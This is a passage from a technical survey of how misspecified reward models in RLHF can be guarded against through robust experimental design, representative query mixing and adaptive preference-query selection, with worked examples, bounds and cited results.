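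These results are consistent with the earlier bound. Lattimore and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on repeated optimal designs has regret of at most order $\sqrt{dT} + \varepsilon T\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The second term grows linearly with $T$, so the average regret per round may level off near $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ instead of falling to zero. If the model fits even one arm very poorly, $\varepsilon$ is large and the bound is too large to be useful.

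### Average error and worst-case error

The picture is much better for a developer who only needs the reward model to be accurate on average, over the same distribution of responses that supplied the training data. Lattimore and colleagues note that the mean squared error is then of order

$$\frac dn + \varepsilon^2$$

after $n$ labels, with no $d$ multiplying the misspecification. Least squares looks for the linear reward with the smallest mean squared error on that distribution, and one with an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ exists. With 100 features, 10,000 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the root-mean-square error is about 0.11, ignoring constants, and it falls towards 0.05 as labels accumulate.

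The average error can be small even when the error on a few responses is large. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05, up to 1% of the responses could be off by 0.5.

The cubic reward $2x^3 - x$, which has a misspecification level of 0.5, shows that a different design can be better for each of the two kinds of error. The table compares a straight line fitted to unlimited ratings at the two ends with one fitted to ratings spread evenly over the interval.

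| Responses rated | Fitted line | Root-mean-square error over the interval | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $-1$ and $1$ | $x$ | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Uniform | $0.2x$ | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Spreading the ratings almost halves the typical error but makes the worst error slightly larger, because the flatter line fits poorly at the two ends. The end-point design is therefore a reasonable way to limit the worst error but a bad way to limit the average error.

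*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) separates the error that no choice of data could remove from the error that the choice of data adds. For the end-point design, the mean squared error over the interval is 0.305. The best straight line would have an error of 0.091, so the other 0.213 comes from where the ratings were collected. Nonlinear models also have a third term, which is negative when the model's own error is in the opposite direction to the error from the data. An unrepresentative dataset can then add less error than its distance from the target distribution would suggest.

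### When the reward model is used somewhere else

A reward model is rarely used on exactly the distribution that it was trained on. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) bound the error in that case. Let $C$ be the largest density ratio, meaning the largest value, over all responses, of a response's probability in use divided by its probability in the training data. If $\mathcal F$ is a finite set of candidate rewards, the mean squared error in use is, with high probability, at most of order

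$$C\,\varepsilon^2 + C\,\frac{\log|\mathcal F|}{n}.$$

More labels shrink only the second term. The first term arises because, even with unlimited labels, the fitted reward can have a mean squared error of up to $\varepsilon^2$ on the training distribution, and switching to the new distribution multiplies each response's contribution to that error by at most $C$.

Amortila and colleagues prove that ordinary least squares can incur this much error. Suppose one candidate reward is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, and another is perfect on 99% of the training data but wrong by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the training data, so least squares would choose the second if its error were even slightly lower. If the developer then uses the reward only on that 1%, $C$ is 100 and the mean squared error is 0.25, whereas the first candidate's would have been 0.0025.

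Amortila and colleagues avoid this with a different fitting rule, which compares each pair of candidate rewards only on the responses where the two differ by more than a threshold. Small gains across most of the data then can't offset a large error in a small region, and the misspecification term no longer grows with $C$. The method still needs $C$ to be finite, so some labels must come from that region.

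Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply a similar bound to RLHF. The learned reward's average error over the trained policy's responses is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

times its root-mean-square error on the training distribution. Here $1+\chi^2$ is the average squared density ratio over the training data. For a policy that concentrates on a typical 1% of the training distribution, the factor is 10, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 could become an average error of 0.5. The bound requires that the policy never produces a response that had no chance of appearing in the training data.

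Optimal designs break that condition by giving most responses zero probability, so $C$ and $\chi^2$ are infinite for almost any realistic use, and neither bound limits the error. The error itself can still be small. When a developer rates only the two ends of the interval, $C$ is infinite but the fitted line is never off by more than $2\varepsilon$. Amortila and colleagues allow any set of candidate rewards, including ones that are accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in one small region. A straight line isn't flexible enough to do that. Rigid models can therefore tolerate poor coverage better if they are nearly right, whereas a neural network that adjusts all its layers probably depends more on having labels near the responses where its scores will matter.

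### Small errors everywhere, or a large error in one place

Optimal designs protect well when the true reward departs from the model by a little across many responses. This is partly because they compare the most extreme responses, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate, which would magnify small errors. Suppose the true reward differs from a straight line by at most $\varepsilon$. If a developer compares responses at $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the slope could be off by $2\varepsilon/0.2 = 10\varepsilon$, which would shift the predicted gap between the shortest and longest responses by $20\varepsilon$. If the developer compares the shortest with the longest instead, the slope is off by at most $\varepsilon$, which shifts any predicted gap by at most $2\varepsilon$.

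The design protects poorly against a reward that departs far from the model in one region, because it may put no labels there. The $\sqrt d$ bound doesn't help, since it scales with $\varepsilon$ and the labels from a saturated design carry no information about $\varepsilon$. The rewards $x - 1 + c(1-x^2)$ from the earlier example have a misspecification level of $|c|/2$, but the ratings at the two ends are the same for every $c$. A developer can rely on the bound only with other evidence that $\varepsilon$ is small.

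Where the large error falls also matters. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows the linear model to be very wrong about bad options, provided its error on each option is at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the gap in value between that option and the best one. The model then still ranks the best option first, and a learner's average loss can shrink to zero. So a reward model could badly misjudge the worst responses and still be safe to optimise. The length example fails this condition because the best response has an intermediate length, and a sloping line always peaks at one end of the range.

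### From ratings to comparisons

The $\sqrt d$ argument also works for comparisons, with little change. The reward gap between two responses can depart from linearity by at most $2\varepsilon$, since each response contributes up to $\varepsilon$. If the design is near-optimal for the feature differences, every predicted gap is within $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the truth. Picking the response with the highest predicted reward loses at most the error in a single gap, so the bound on that loss is the same as with ratings.

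This assumes that annotators report reward gaps directly, but they report choices, and the developer fits a logistic model to them. We can rewrite the logistic fit as a least-squares fit that weights each pair by the slope of $\sigma$ at some point between the true gap and the fitted one. That slope is 0.25 when the gap is zero and about 0.0177 when it is 4. If no compared pair has a true or fitted gap above 4, the $\sqrt{2d}$ term grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{0.25/0.0177} \approx 3.8$. The bound quickly gets worse with larger gaps. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a coverage bound for comparison data that assumes a correct model. It has the same weakness, because it multiplies the coverage term by a factor that is exponential in the range of the rewards. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) also notes that learning from Bradley-Terry choices inherits the technical difficulties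 of logistic models.

For comparisons, the density ratio has to cover pairs as well as single responses. The ratio can be small over single responses but very large over pairs, as in the DPO example from Gopalan and colleagues.

Most of these theorems are about picking the response with the highest predicted reward, but RLHF trains a policy under a KL penalty. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that repeatedly updates its policy, samples responses from it and observes noisy rewards. They show that misspecification adds at most order $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ to the average loss per round on the penalised objective, with no factor of $\sqrt d$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 0.025, ignoring constants. Without the penalty, the corresponding figure $\varepsilon\sqrt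 d$ would be 0.5 for 100 features, although the two objectives aren't strictly comparable.

The square appears because the penalised objective is smooth around its optimum, so a small error in the reward causes very little loss. A weaker penalty removes much of this benefit, and with $\beta = 0.01$ the figure rises to 0.25. The result also depends on fresh rewards for the learner's current responses, which a developer with a fixed set of comparisons doesn't have. Hong and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is known, though they outline a way to search over possible values, and leave preference feedback to future work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists this kind of error amplification among the field's most important open problems.

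## Which designs protect against a wrong model, and what do they cost?

An optimal design minimises variance, assuming the model is correct. A robust design accepts some extra variance to reduce the bias that appears if the model is wrong. Statisticians have studied this tradeoff since 1959, mostly for ratings, and only some of their results apply to comparisons.

### Moving the queries inward

In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) assume that a fitted model is always somewhat wrong. Their simplest case is a straight line fitted to a curve.

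Suppose the true reward is $a + bx + cx^2$, each rating has noise variance $s^2$, and the developer fits a line. Half of the $n$ ratings are at $-m$ and half at $m$. The curvature raises the true reward by $cm^2$ at both points, so the fitted line has the right slope but its intercept is too high by $cm^2$. At $x$, the average prediction is therefore off by $c(m^2 - x^2)$, and its variance is $(s^2/n)(1 + x^2/m^2)$. Averaged over the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the mean squared error is

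$$\frac{s^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{1}{3m^2}\Big) \;+\; c^2\Big(\frac15-\frac{2m^2}{3}+m^4\Big).$$

With the ratings at the two ends, the variance factor is 1.33 and the bias factor is 0.533. The bias factor is smallest at $m = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$, where it is 0.089 and the variance factor is 2. Moving the ratings inward to this point raises the variance by 50% and cuts the squared bias by a factor of six. This lowers the mean squared error when $nc^2/s^2$ exceeds 1.5.

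A curvature of only 0.04 meets this threshold when there are 1,000 ratings and the noise variance is 1. Values of $m$ between 0.577 and 1 do even better when the curvature is small, and the end points are the best choice only if $nc^2/s^2$ is at most 0.25.

Box and Draper calculated the best $m$ for several mixtures of the two errors. It is 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much error as bias, 0.62 when they contribute equally, and 0.58 when there is only bias. So even a developer who expects mostly sampling error should query closer to 0.58 than to 1. Box and Draper thought an experimenter who had to ignore one of the two errors might do better to ignore sampling error.

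They also proved that, for polynomials, the average bias is smallest when the queries have the same moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on) as a uniform distribution over the region, up to the sum of the degrees of the fitted and true polynomials. That sum is 3 when a line is fitted to a quadratic. Two points at $\pm0.577$ meet this condition. A design with a sixth of the ratings at each end and two thirds at $x = 0$ also meets it, with the same average variance and bias. Because this design has three points, it leaves a residual that can reveal the curve.

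The result also holds with several features. *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes* (Draper and Guttman, 1992) treats the unknown curvature as random. With two features, a region of radius 1 and four queries at the corners of a square, each query's best distance from the centre is 1.04 if the curvature coefficients have a fifth of the variance of the rating noise, and 0.79 if they have the same variance.

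In the length example, where the true reward is $x - x^2$, moving the ratings to $\pm0.577$ changes the fitted line from $x - 1$ to $x - 1/3$ and reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.73 to 0.30. However, the slope is still 1, so the reward model still ranks the longest response first.

### Why this example needs ratings

When annotators compare $-m$ with $m$, the curvature and the intercept both cancel. A smaller $m$ improved only the intercept, so here moving the pair inward to $\pm0.577$ triples the variance of the slope without changing the bias in any predicted gap.

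Comparisons do have a trade-off when the true reward departs from the line in opposite directions on the two sides. For the earlier cubic, $2x^3 - x$, the pair $(-m, m)$ gives a slope of $2m^2 - 1$. The slope that best predicts the gaps between random pairs is 0.2, which the developer can get by comparing responses at $\pm0.77$. If we treat comparisons as linear, this design needs 1.67 times as many labels as the end-point design for the same precision, far fewer than random pairs need. But the developer would have to know the shape of the cubic to find the right pair, and could then add an $x^3$ term to the model instead.

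### Huber's minimax design

In 1975 the statistician Peter Huber dropped the assumption that the designer knows what kind of curve to expect. Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, surveys this approach, which he extended to models with many features. It writes the true reward as

$$r(x) = \theta\cdot f(x) + \psi(x),$$

where $f(x)$ holds the model's features, including the constant. The weights $\theta$ are those that fit the true reward best when every $x$ counts equally, so the departure $\psi$ satisfies $\int f\psi\,dx = 0$. The class of departures contains every such $\psi$ with $\int\psi^2dx \le \tau^2/n$. The division by $n$ keeps bias and sampling error at a similar size as labels accumulate.

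For each design, one finds the departure in this class that makes the average squared error largest. The minimax design is the one whose largest error is smallest. That error is proportional to

$$(1-\nu)\,V(\xi) + \nu\,B(\xi), \qquad \nu = \frac{\tau^2}{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

$V$ is proportional to the average variance of the predictions. $B$ is the worst-case squared bias as a multiple of the departure's size, and it can't be below 1 because no fitted line can remove $\psi$. The tuning constant $\nu$ reflects how much the developer worries about bias compared with noise.

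For a straight line on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, Huber's solution places queries more densely toward the ends than in the middle. *Jittering and Clustering* (Wiens, 2024) gives formulas from which we can calculate how much efficiency this design loses.

| $\nu$ | Density of queries | Average variance, relative to the end-point design | Worst-case bias $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half at each end | 1 | Unbounded |
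| 0.24 | $1.5x^2$ | 1.17 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | $0.25 + 0.76x^2$ | 1.28 | 1.2 |
| 1 | Uniform | 1.5 | 1 |

The first steps away from the end points reduce the possible bias the most. Accepting 17% more variance limits the bias to 1.8, when before it had no limit.

The unbounded entry follows from a theorem that Wiens proved in 1992. When the possible responses fill an interval or a region with positive volume, any design that gives positive probability to a set with zero length or volume, such as a single point, has infinite worst-case error over this class. The class limits only the integral of $\psi^2$, and changing $\psi$ at one point doesn't change the integral. We can therefore make the departure at a queried point as large as we like, and every label there pulls the fitted line towards it. The theorem applies to any finite list of queries, even a thousand evenly spaced ones. Wiens considers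 such isolated departures unrealistic and accepts approximating the ideal density with ordinary points.

In Huber's class, the end-point design does badly because it relies entirely on two responses, which may be unlike the rest. This danger differs from a blind spot, because the true reward in this class can't depart far from the model across a wide stretch of unqueried responses.

A developer's pool of responses is finite, so the worst-case bias is finite too, but for some designs it grows with the pool. In *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, Wiens (2025) calculates this bias, $B$, for a straight-line model and $N$ equally spaced candidates. $B$ is 1 for the uniform design and $N/2$ for the end-point design, so with a million candidates the end-point design's $B$ would be 500,000. With 40 candidates, the uniform design has a twentieth of the end-point design's worst-case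 bias but 48% more variance.

### The answer depends on the departures one fears

Several statisticians limited the departure at each point, $|\psi(x)| \le \varphi(x)$, instead of limiting its integral, which can lead to the opposite advice. According to Wiens's survey, the minimax designs for such classes commonly concentrate on a few extreme points again. He calls them clearly not robust because they take no observations in the interior. In *Minimax Regression Designs Under Uniform Departure Models*, Tang (1993) proves that a classical extrapolation design by Kiefer and Wolfowitz is minimax against departures with a uniform bound. These results are consistent with the $\sqrt d$ bound of Lattimore and colleagues, which also assumes a small departure everywhere and favours concentrated designs.

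Recommended designs can differ widely, as an experiment in the survey shows. Researchers had 235 animals and wanted to estimate the effect of a carcinogen at a dose of 0.5, using doses between 1 and 500 and a cubic model. The minimum-variance design used four doses. A minimax design for smooth functions with a bounded derivative put 232 of the animals at the lowest dose. Another minimax design, which used an integral bound like Huber's, spread them in clusters over many doses. Each design is optimal by its own criterion, and researchers can't use the data to choose among them because they must pick a design before collecting it.

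A developer collecting preference data therefore has to decide what kind of error is plausible. Huber's class also treats every $x$ as equally important, which is why the uniform design has the lowest worst-case bias. If the developer cares about a different distribution of responses, the design with the lowest worst-case bias follows that distribution instead.

### Clusters and caps on bias

Wiens notes that computed minimax designs often look like the classical optimal design with its repeated queries spread over nearby points. For a cubic model, the design that minimises average variance puts 15% of the ratings at each end and 35% at each of $\pm0.447$. A robust design with 20 ratings keeps the two ends but spreads the inner ratings over five lengths on each side, from 0.33 to 0.54.

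A developer could easily do the same with preference data by showing 10,000 annotators many different pairs instead of the same very short and very long response. In the one-feature example, if the short responses come from the lowest 5% of the interval ($-1$ to $-0.9$) and the long ones from the highest 5%, precision falls by only about 10%. The fit no longer depends on the quirks of two particular texts, such as a factual mistake in the long one. But there is still no data from the middle of the range, so clustering doesn't solve the padding problem.

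Wiens also studies random versions of these designs. One, which he calls jittering, centres a small interval on each of $n$ points that represent Huber's density and draws one query from each interval. If the intervals together cover a share $c$ of the range and $\nu$ is at least 0.24, the sampling density has a worst-case bias $B$ of $1/c$, which is 2 for half the range and 10 for a tenth of it. In his simulations of 1,000 designs with ten queries each, one draw per interval gave smaller and more consistent errors than unrestricted draws from the same density. The randomness protects against a wrong model because the departure can't be tailored to the queries before they are drawn. Once they are drawn, a spike at a chosen point could again cause unlimited error.

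The tuning constant $\nu$ has little intuitive meaning for someone planning a study. Wiens considers two more natural goals, minimizing the variance subject to a cap on the worst-case bias and minimizing the worst-case bias subject to a cap on the variance. He proves that Huber-type minimax designs achieve both, with a value of $\nu$ that depends on the cap. For the line with 40 candidates, a developer who wants the square root of the worst-case bias to be about a third of the square root of the variance can use the design with $\nu = 0.28$.

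He also gives an example with no trade-off. The model is a line through the origin, as in comparisons, and the queries are split symmetrically among $-1$, $0$ and $1$. Every such design has the same worst-case bias, so putting all the queries at the end points is best for every value of $\nu$.

### Few robust designs exist for choices

Few robust designs exist specifically for Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce data. Zhao and Jun review recent methods for choosing preference queries and describe D-optimal design as particularly popular. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good the approximations are. Even optimal designs that assume the model is correct are hard to derive for comparisons. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reports a solution for a Bradley-Terry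 model with two factors but says that general results seem difficult for more complex cases.

*Robust designs for misspecified logistic models* (Adewale and Wiens, 2009) is probably the closest existing work. It extends the minimax approach to logistic regression and limits departures from the linear part of the model in much the same way as Huber's class. Bradley-Terry with a linear reward is a logistic regression on feature differences, so the method could be adapted. The class would need one change, because if annotators follow Bradley-Terry and only the reward has the wrong shape, the departure for a pair is $\psi(y_1) - \psi(y_2)$. An unusual response then distorts every comparison that includes it.

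Another approach, used by researchers who design choice surveys, is to plan for several possible models at once. Errore, Nachstheim and Li, in *Maximin Model Robust Discrete Choice Experiments*, consider models with main effects only, models that add interactions, and second-order models. They look for the design with the highest worst-case efficiency across these models. Rose, Scarpa and Bliemer (2008), in *Incorporating model uncertainty into the generation of efficient stated choice experiments*, average over models instead.

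The list can also include different rules for choosing. The software in *New software tools for creating stated choice experimental designs* (van Cranenburgh and Collins, 2019) allows for people who minimise regret, which they feel wherever a rejected option beats the chosen one on some attribute. Such people favour compromise options with no serious weakness. The software minimises a weighted sum of the D-errors (a measure of imprecision) under regret minimisation and under the usual utility model. In tests, a design made for one rule could be inefficient for the other.

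These designs keep the estimates precise for whichever listed model the analyst fits. This helps if the analyst later chooses the right model, but it doesn't protect against bias if the analyst fits the wrong one. No weighting covers a model that isn't on the list.

### Designing for a richer model

A developer can use the same idea to defend a reward model by adding terms that might matter, such as squared length, and choosing queries so that these terms can be estimated from the data.

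Fitting a quadratic to ratings from its three-point D-optimal design raises the average variance factor to 2.4, from 1.33 for a line fitted to the two ends, but removes the bias from curvature. The quadratic has lower total error than that line once $nc^2/s^2$ exceeds 2, and lower total error than the line fitted at $\pm0.577$ once $nc^2/s^2$ exceeds 4.5. With 1,000 ratings and a noise variance of 1, the second threshold corresponds to a curvature of about 0.07, so fitting a quadratic is better than choosing different points for a line unless the curve is very slight.

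A developer who still mostly believes in the line can give up less precision. Wiens describes a 1982 method by Studden that maximises precision for the simple model while guaranteeing a chosen share of the best possible precision for the extra term. To get half of the best possible precision for the curvature, the developer moves about 15% of the ratings to the middle and splits the rest between the two ends. This raises the variance of the fitted slope by 17%.

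This defence works for comparisons too. Suppose 80% of the comparisons are between the shortest and longest responses, 10% between the shortest and the middle one, and 10% between the middle one and the longest. If we treat comparisons as linear, estimating the slope with the same precision takes 18% more labels than comparing only the shortest and longest. With the true reward $x - x^2$ and 10,000 labels, the coefficient on $x^2$ has a standard error of about 0.05. Its true value is $-1$, so the developer would learn that padding is bad and rank the response at $x = 0.5$ first or nearly first.

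With many features, the number of extra labels needed depends on how many terms the developer adds. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the number of labels needed for a given worst-case precision is proportional to the number of weights. Adding squared length to a model with 100 features raises the number of weights from 100 to 101, so the developer needs only 1% more labels. Adding every square and every product of two features raises it to 5,150, which requires about 50 times as many labels.

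Adding a term to the model helps only if someone thinks of the right one. An optimal design for a richer model still concentrates its queries, just on slightly more responses. If annotators compare only the shortest, middle and longest responses, the earlier cubic still looks like a straight line.

### Mixing in representative queries

A developer who can't name the likely error can reserve a share $a$ of the budget for representative queries and give the rest to the optimal design. "Representative" here means drawn from the distribution on which the reward model will be used, such as pairs of responses from the reference policy. The mixture is

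$$\xi_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,\xi_{\text{opt}} + a\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the representative distribution. This needs no class of departures and no search over designs, so it works for a pool of any size.

Its cost has a simple limit. Information matrices add up, so $M_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)M_{\text{opt}} + aM_\rho$. The second part can only add information, so $M_{\text{mix}}$ is at least $(1-a)M_{\text{opt}}$ in every direction. Taking inverses reverses the inequality, and for every feature vector $z$,

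$$z^\top M_{\text{mix}}^{-1}z \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-a}\; z^\top M_{\text{opt}}^{-1}z.$$

No prediction's variance grows by more than a factor of $1/(1-a)$. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the same argument works with the full information matrices.

The mixture gives every query at least $a$ times its probability under $\rho$. The density ratio $\rho/\xi_{\text{mix}}$, which controls the error of a reward model used away from its training data, is therefore at most $1/a$, whereas the corresponding ratio for the optimal design alone is usually infinite.

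| Representative share $a$ | Largest increase in variance | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 |

The variance often rises by less than the limit. In the one-feature setting with $a = 0.2$ and uniform ratings as the representative part, the variance of the slope rises by 15%. For comparisons treated as linear, it rises by 20%, because random pairs give less information about the slope than the extreme pair does.

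But the mixture helps little if the developer still fits a straight line. With the cubic and $a = 0.2$, the best slope for random pairs is 0.2, but the extreme pairs still dominate the least-squares fit, so its slope falls only from 1 to 0.97. The mixture also has an unbounded worst-case bias in Huber's class, because it still puts a large share of the labels on single points. A cap on the density ratio limits how much larger the error can be in use than on the training data, but the training error can itself be large if the model is rigid and wrong.

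The representative labels are more valuable when the developer uses them to fit a better model. With the reward $x - x^2$, 10,000 comparisons and $a = 0.2$, the coefficient on $x^2$ has a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the design made for a quadratic with the same number of labels. But the developer can also use the representative pairs to detect the cubic, or a bump at some particular length, without suspecting either in advance. The mixture is therefore the more sensible default for a large reward model, because nobody can list such a model's likely errors.

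Choosing $a$ is a judgement about how far to trust the model. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) partly automates a similar choice in a related problem. It considers a path of sampling rules between uniform sampling and sampling based on estimates of where a predictor's errors are large, and picks the rule with the smallest worst-case variance, given that the error estimates may be wrong. If they could be very wrong, it picks a rule close to uniform. The method protects against bad error estimates but not against a reward model with the wrong functional form.

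### What no design can fill

Spreading queries evenly works on an interval, but not in the feature space of a language model. With 10 features at 10 levels each, there are 10 billion combinations. With 100 features at only two levels each, there are about $10^{30}$. Matching moments, as Box and Draper recommend, is less demanding, but the number of moments also grows quickly. To guard a linear model in 100 features against every quadratic departure, the design would have to match about 177,000 moments.

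A random sample from the representative distribution approximately matches all of those moments without anyone computing them, which is another reason to prefer the mixture. The sample can still miss rare responses. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels with $a = 0.2$, so that 2,000 of the queries are representative, and some kind of response appears in one in 10,000 representative queries. There is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 includes that kind of response, even though the cap of 5 on the density ratio applies to it.

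The cap also applies only to the distribution the developer sampled. If training makes a response 1,000 times more likely than it was under the reference policy, the density ratio for that response can reach 5,000, and a rare response that annotators never saw may become common.

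## Can adaptive queries, reweighting or model checks find the blind spots?

A developer who plans every query in advance can't react to what annotators say. The developer could instead let early answers guide later queries, reweight the labels after collecting them, or test the fitted model for signs that it is wrong.

### Why a linear model's uncertainty can't reveal its mistakes

Adaptive methods usually query wherever the current model is least certain. But when annotators give ratings, the reward model is linear and the noise is known, the variance of a prediction depends only on which responses were rated, not on the ratings themselves. A new rating therefore changes the fitted reward but not the choice of the next query.

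An experimenter could therefore write down the whole sequence of queries without running the experiment, as Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. In the long run, that sequence is the D-optimal design.

In the one-feature example, the model's uncertainty stays highest at the two ends, so the method keeps querying there, however far the true reward at $x=0$ is from the line.

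Estimating the noise variance from the residuals hardly helps. A badly fitting line raises the estimate, but a higher estimate multiplies the variance of every prediction by the same factor, so the same response remains the least certain.

### Logistic and neural reward models

With Bradley-Terry comparisons, the answers do affect the next query. The information from a pair depends on $p(1-p)$, and the developer calculates $p$ from the current fit, which is still a straight line.

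Suppose the true reward is $3x - 3x^2$ and the first comparisons are between the two ends. The fitted slope is 3, and at that slope the model treats $(-0.4, 0.4)$ and $(0.2, 1)$ as equally good choices for the next query. It predicts that the longer response wins 92% of the time in either pair, which is correct for the first, but in the second the longer response wins only 38% of the time. Adaptive selection can therefore reveal the curvature, but only by chance. Even if it does, the logistic fit settles on a compromise slope, and the calculated uncertainty keeps shrinking as labels accumulate.

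Neural reward models learn their features, so new labels can also change which responses look unusual. Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal selection to the outputs of the second-to-last layer and retrain the whole network after each batch. Within a round, however, they treat the current features as exactly right and account only for uncertainty in the final layer's weights.

Another common approach is to train several networks and measure how much their rewards disagree. This reveals a blind spot only if the networks make different predictions there. Ten straight lines fitted to comparisons of the two ends all have slopes near 1, so they all make nearly the same wrong prediction about the middle. Flexible networks can disagree more, but they often share most of their layers, which can limit their disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates for reward models, finds that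 the starting model also matters and suggests that most earlier work would have done better to start from one already tuned for reward modelling.

### Active-learning bias

Active-learning bias is the error that remains when a developer chooses queries adaptively, beyond that of the best fit the model class allows on the distribution of interest. Sloman and colleagues measured it in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 queries each, in which the true curve was quadratic.

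When the fitted model was quadratic or cubic, adaptive queries reduced the error faster than random ones, but both methods ended up with the same error. When the fitted model was a straight line, adaptive queries ended up with a larger error than random ones. The bias increased as the true curve got further from a line.

They then assumed a noise standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100, and the bias disappeared. This assumption also changes the queries slightly, so they repeated the test with the original queries and got almost the same improvement. The gain therefore came from less confident predictions rather than better data. Their error measure penalises confident mistakes more than uncertain ones, so the fitted line may be no closer to the truth. For a reward model, that would make the scores better calibrated without necessarily improving the ranking.

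Another of their simulations is closer to preference data. Simulated people chose between a gamble and a sure outcome of zero, and the fitted model assumed that they maximise expected utility. When that assumption held, adaptive selection led to faster learning than random selection. When the choices came from cumulative prospect theory, a better description of how people treat risk, adaptive selection led to systematically larger errors. The answers affected later queries, but this didn't correct the wrong model.

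### Rules that look for the model's errors

In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang and colleagues try to build protection into the selection rule. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best function in the model class for the target distribution, and $\hat f$ the fitted one. They split the mean squared error over that distribution into

$$\mathbb{E}(\bar f-f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat f-\bar f)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big].$$

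Only the last two terms depend on the choice of data. The aim is to keep the second small and make the third negative.

Their rule, R-IDeA, gives each candidate query $x$ the score

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)\,\Big(1-\lambda\frac{D(H\cup\{x\})}{D(H)}\Big)\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{|\hat f(x)-g(x)|-\tau}{\kappa}\Big).$$

EIG, the expected information gain, is the usual measure of how much a query should reduce uncertainty about the parameters. $H$ is the set of queries so far, and $D$ measures how much a set of queries differs from the target distribution, so the middle factor favours representative queries. The last factor uses a second function, $g$, trained to fit the same answers while differing from $\hat f$. It favours queries on which the two functions differ.

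In the first experiment, Tang and colleagues fitted a line to a quadratic using 10 queries. R-IDeA had the lowest error, followed by a simpler rule without the last factor. Both beat random selection and the standard information-gain rule. But the third error term is always zero for a linear model fitted this way, so R-IDeA's lead over the simpler rule can't have come from errors cancelling. More likely, its queries happened to be better placed.

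R-IDeA also did best in the main versions of two nonlinear problems, locating hidden signal sources and modelling drug concentrations. However, it did worse than random selection at some settings of $\lambda$ and $\tau$ in both problems, and again when fitting a line to a cubic. Nobody yet has a systematic way to choose these settings, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't tune them by comparing errors as the experimenters could.

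Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how the model is updated after each answer. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data, but they multiply the prior by $\exp(-\omega\ell)$, where $\ell$ is a loss that can give less weight to suspicious answers and $\omega$ sets how strongly the data count. They use the same loss to calculate the expected gain from each query.

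Barlas and colleagues tested the new method with outliers and with wrong assumptions about noise. In the drug problem, with five measurements and a 50% chance that each was an outlier, it did better than standard Bayesian design. It learned more slowly than standard Bayesian design when the model was right. R-IDeA's error was so much higher in the two misspecified versions that they left it off the chart. In a problem where an agent chooses between baskets of goods, one version of the new method had low error whether or not the model was right.

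Outliers are a different problem from fitting a straight line to a curved reward. If annotators rate the response at $x=0$ near 0 when the line predicts $-1$, a method that gives less weight to outliers may discount the ratings that show the line is wrong.

### Active and random selection on language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways to select pairs, using responses from three language models and two datasets. A stronger reward model labelled the pairs in place of annotators. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results, whether or not it took earlier labels into account. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones.

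In one test, Shen and colleagues used the fitted reward to pick the best of 500 responses to each prompt. This is a fairly demanding test for blind spots, because a single overrated response is enough to spoil the pick. The result suggests that D-optimal selection can work well when the network relearns its features as labels arrive, although they warn that it depends on informative embeddings.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also report a large gain. They collected responses from 30 open models, estimated each response's reward and uncertainty, and had a language model judge one pair per prompt. Their two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. With as little as a sixth of the annotations, the resulting data matched or beat data from fixed selection methods. The new rules also beat existing adaptive ones, including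 one that picks the most uncertain pair.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The authors trained models with DPO on pairs of responses from the current policy, which a judge model labelled during training. The active method kept the prompts with the most varied responses and then chose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three runs. The win rate is against the model before DPO, and the accuracy change is in percentage points on seven standard benchmarks.

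| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
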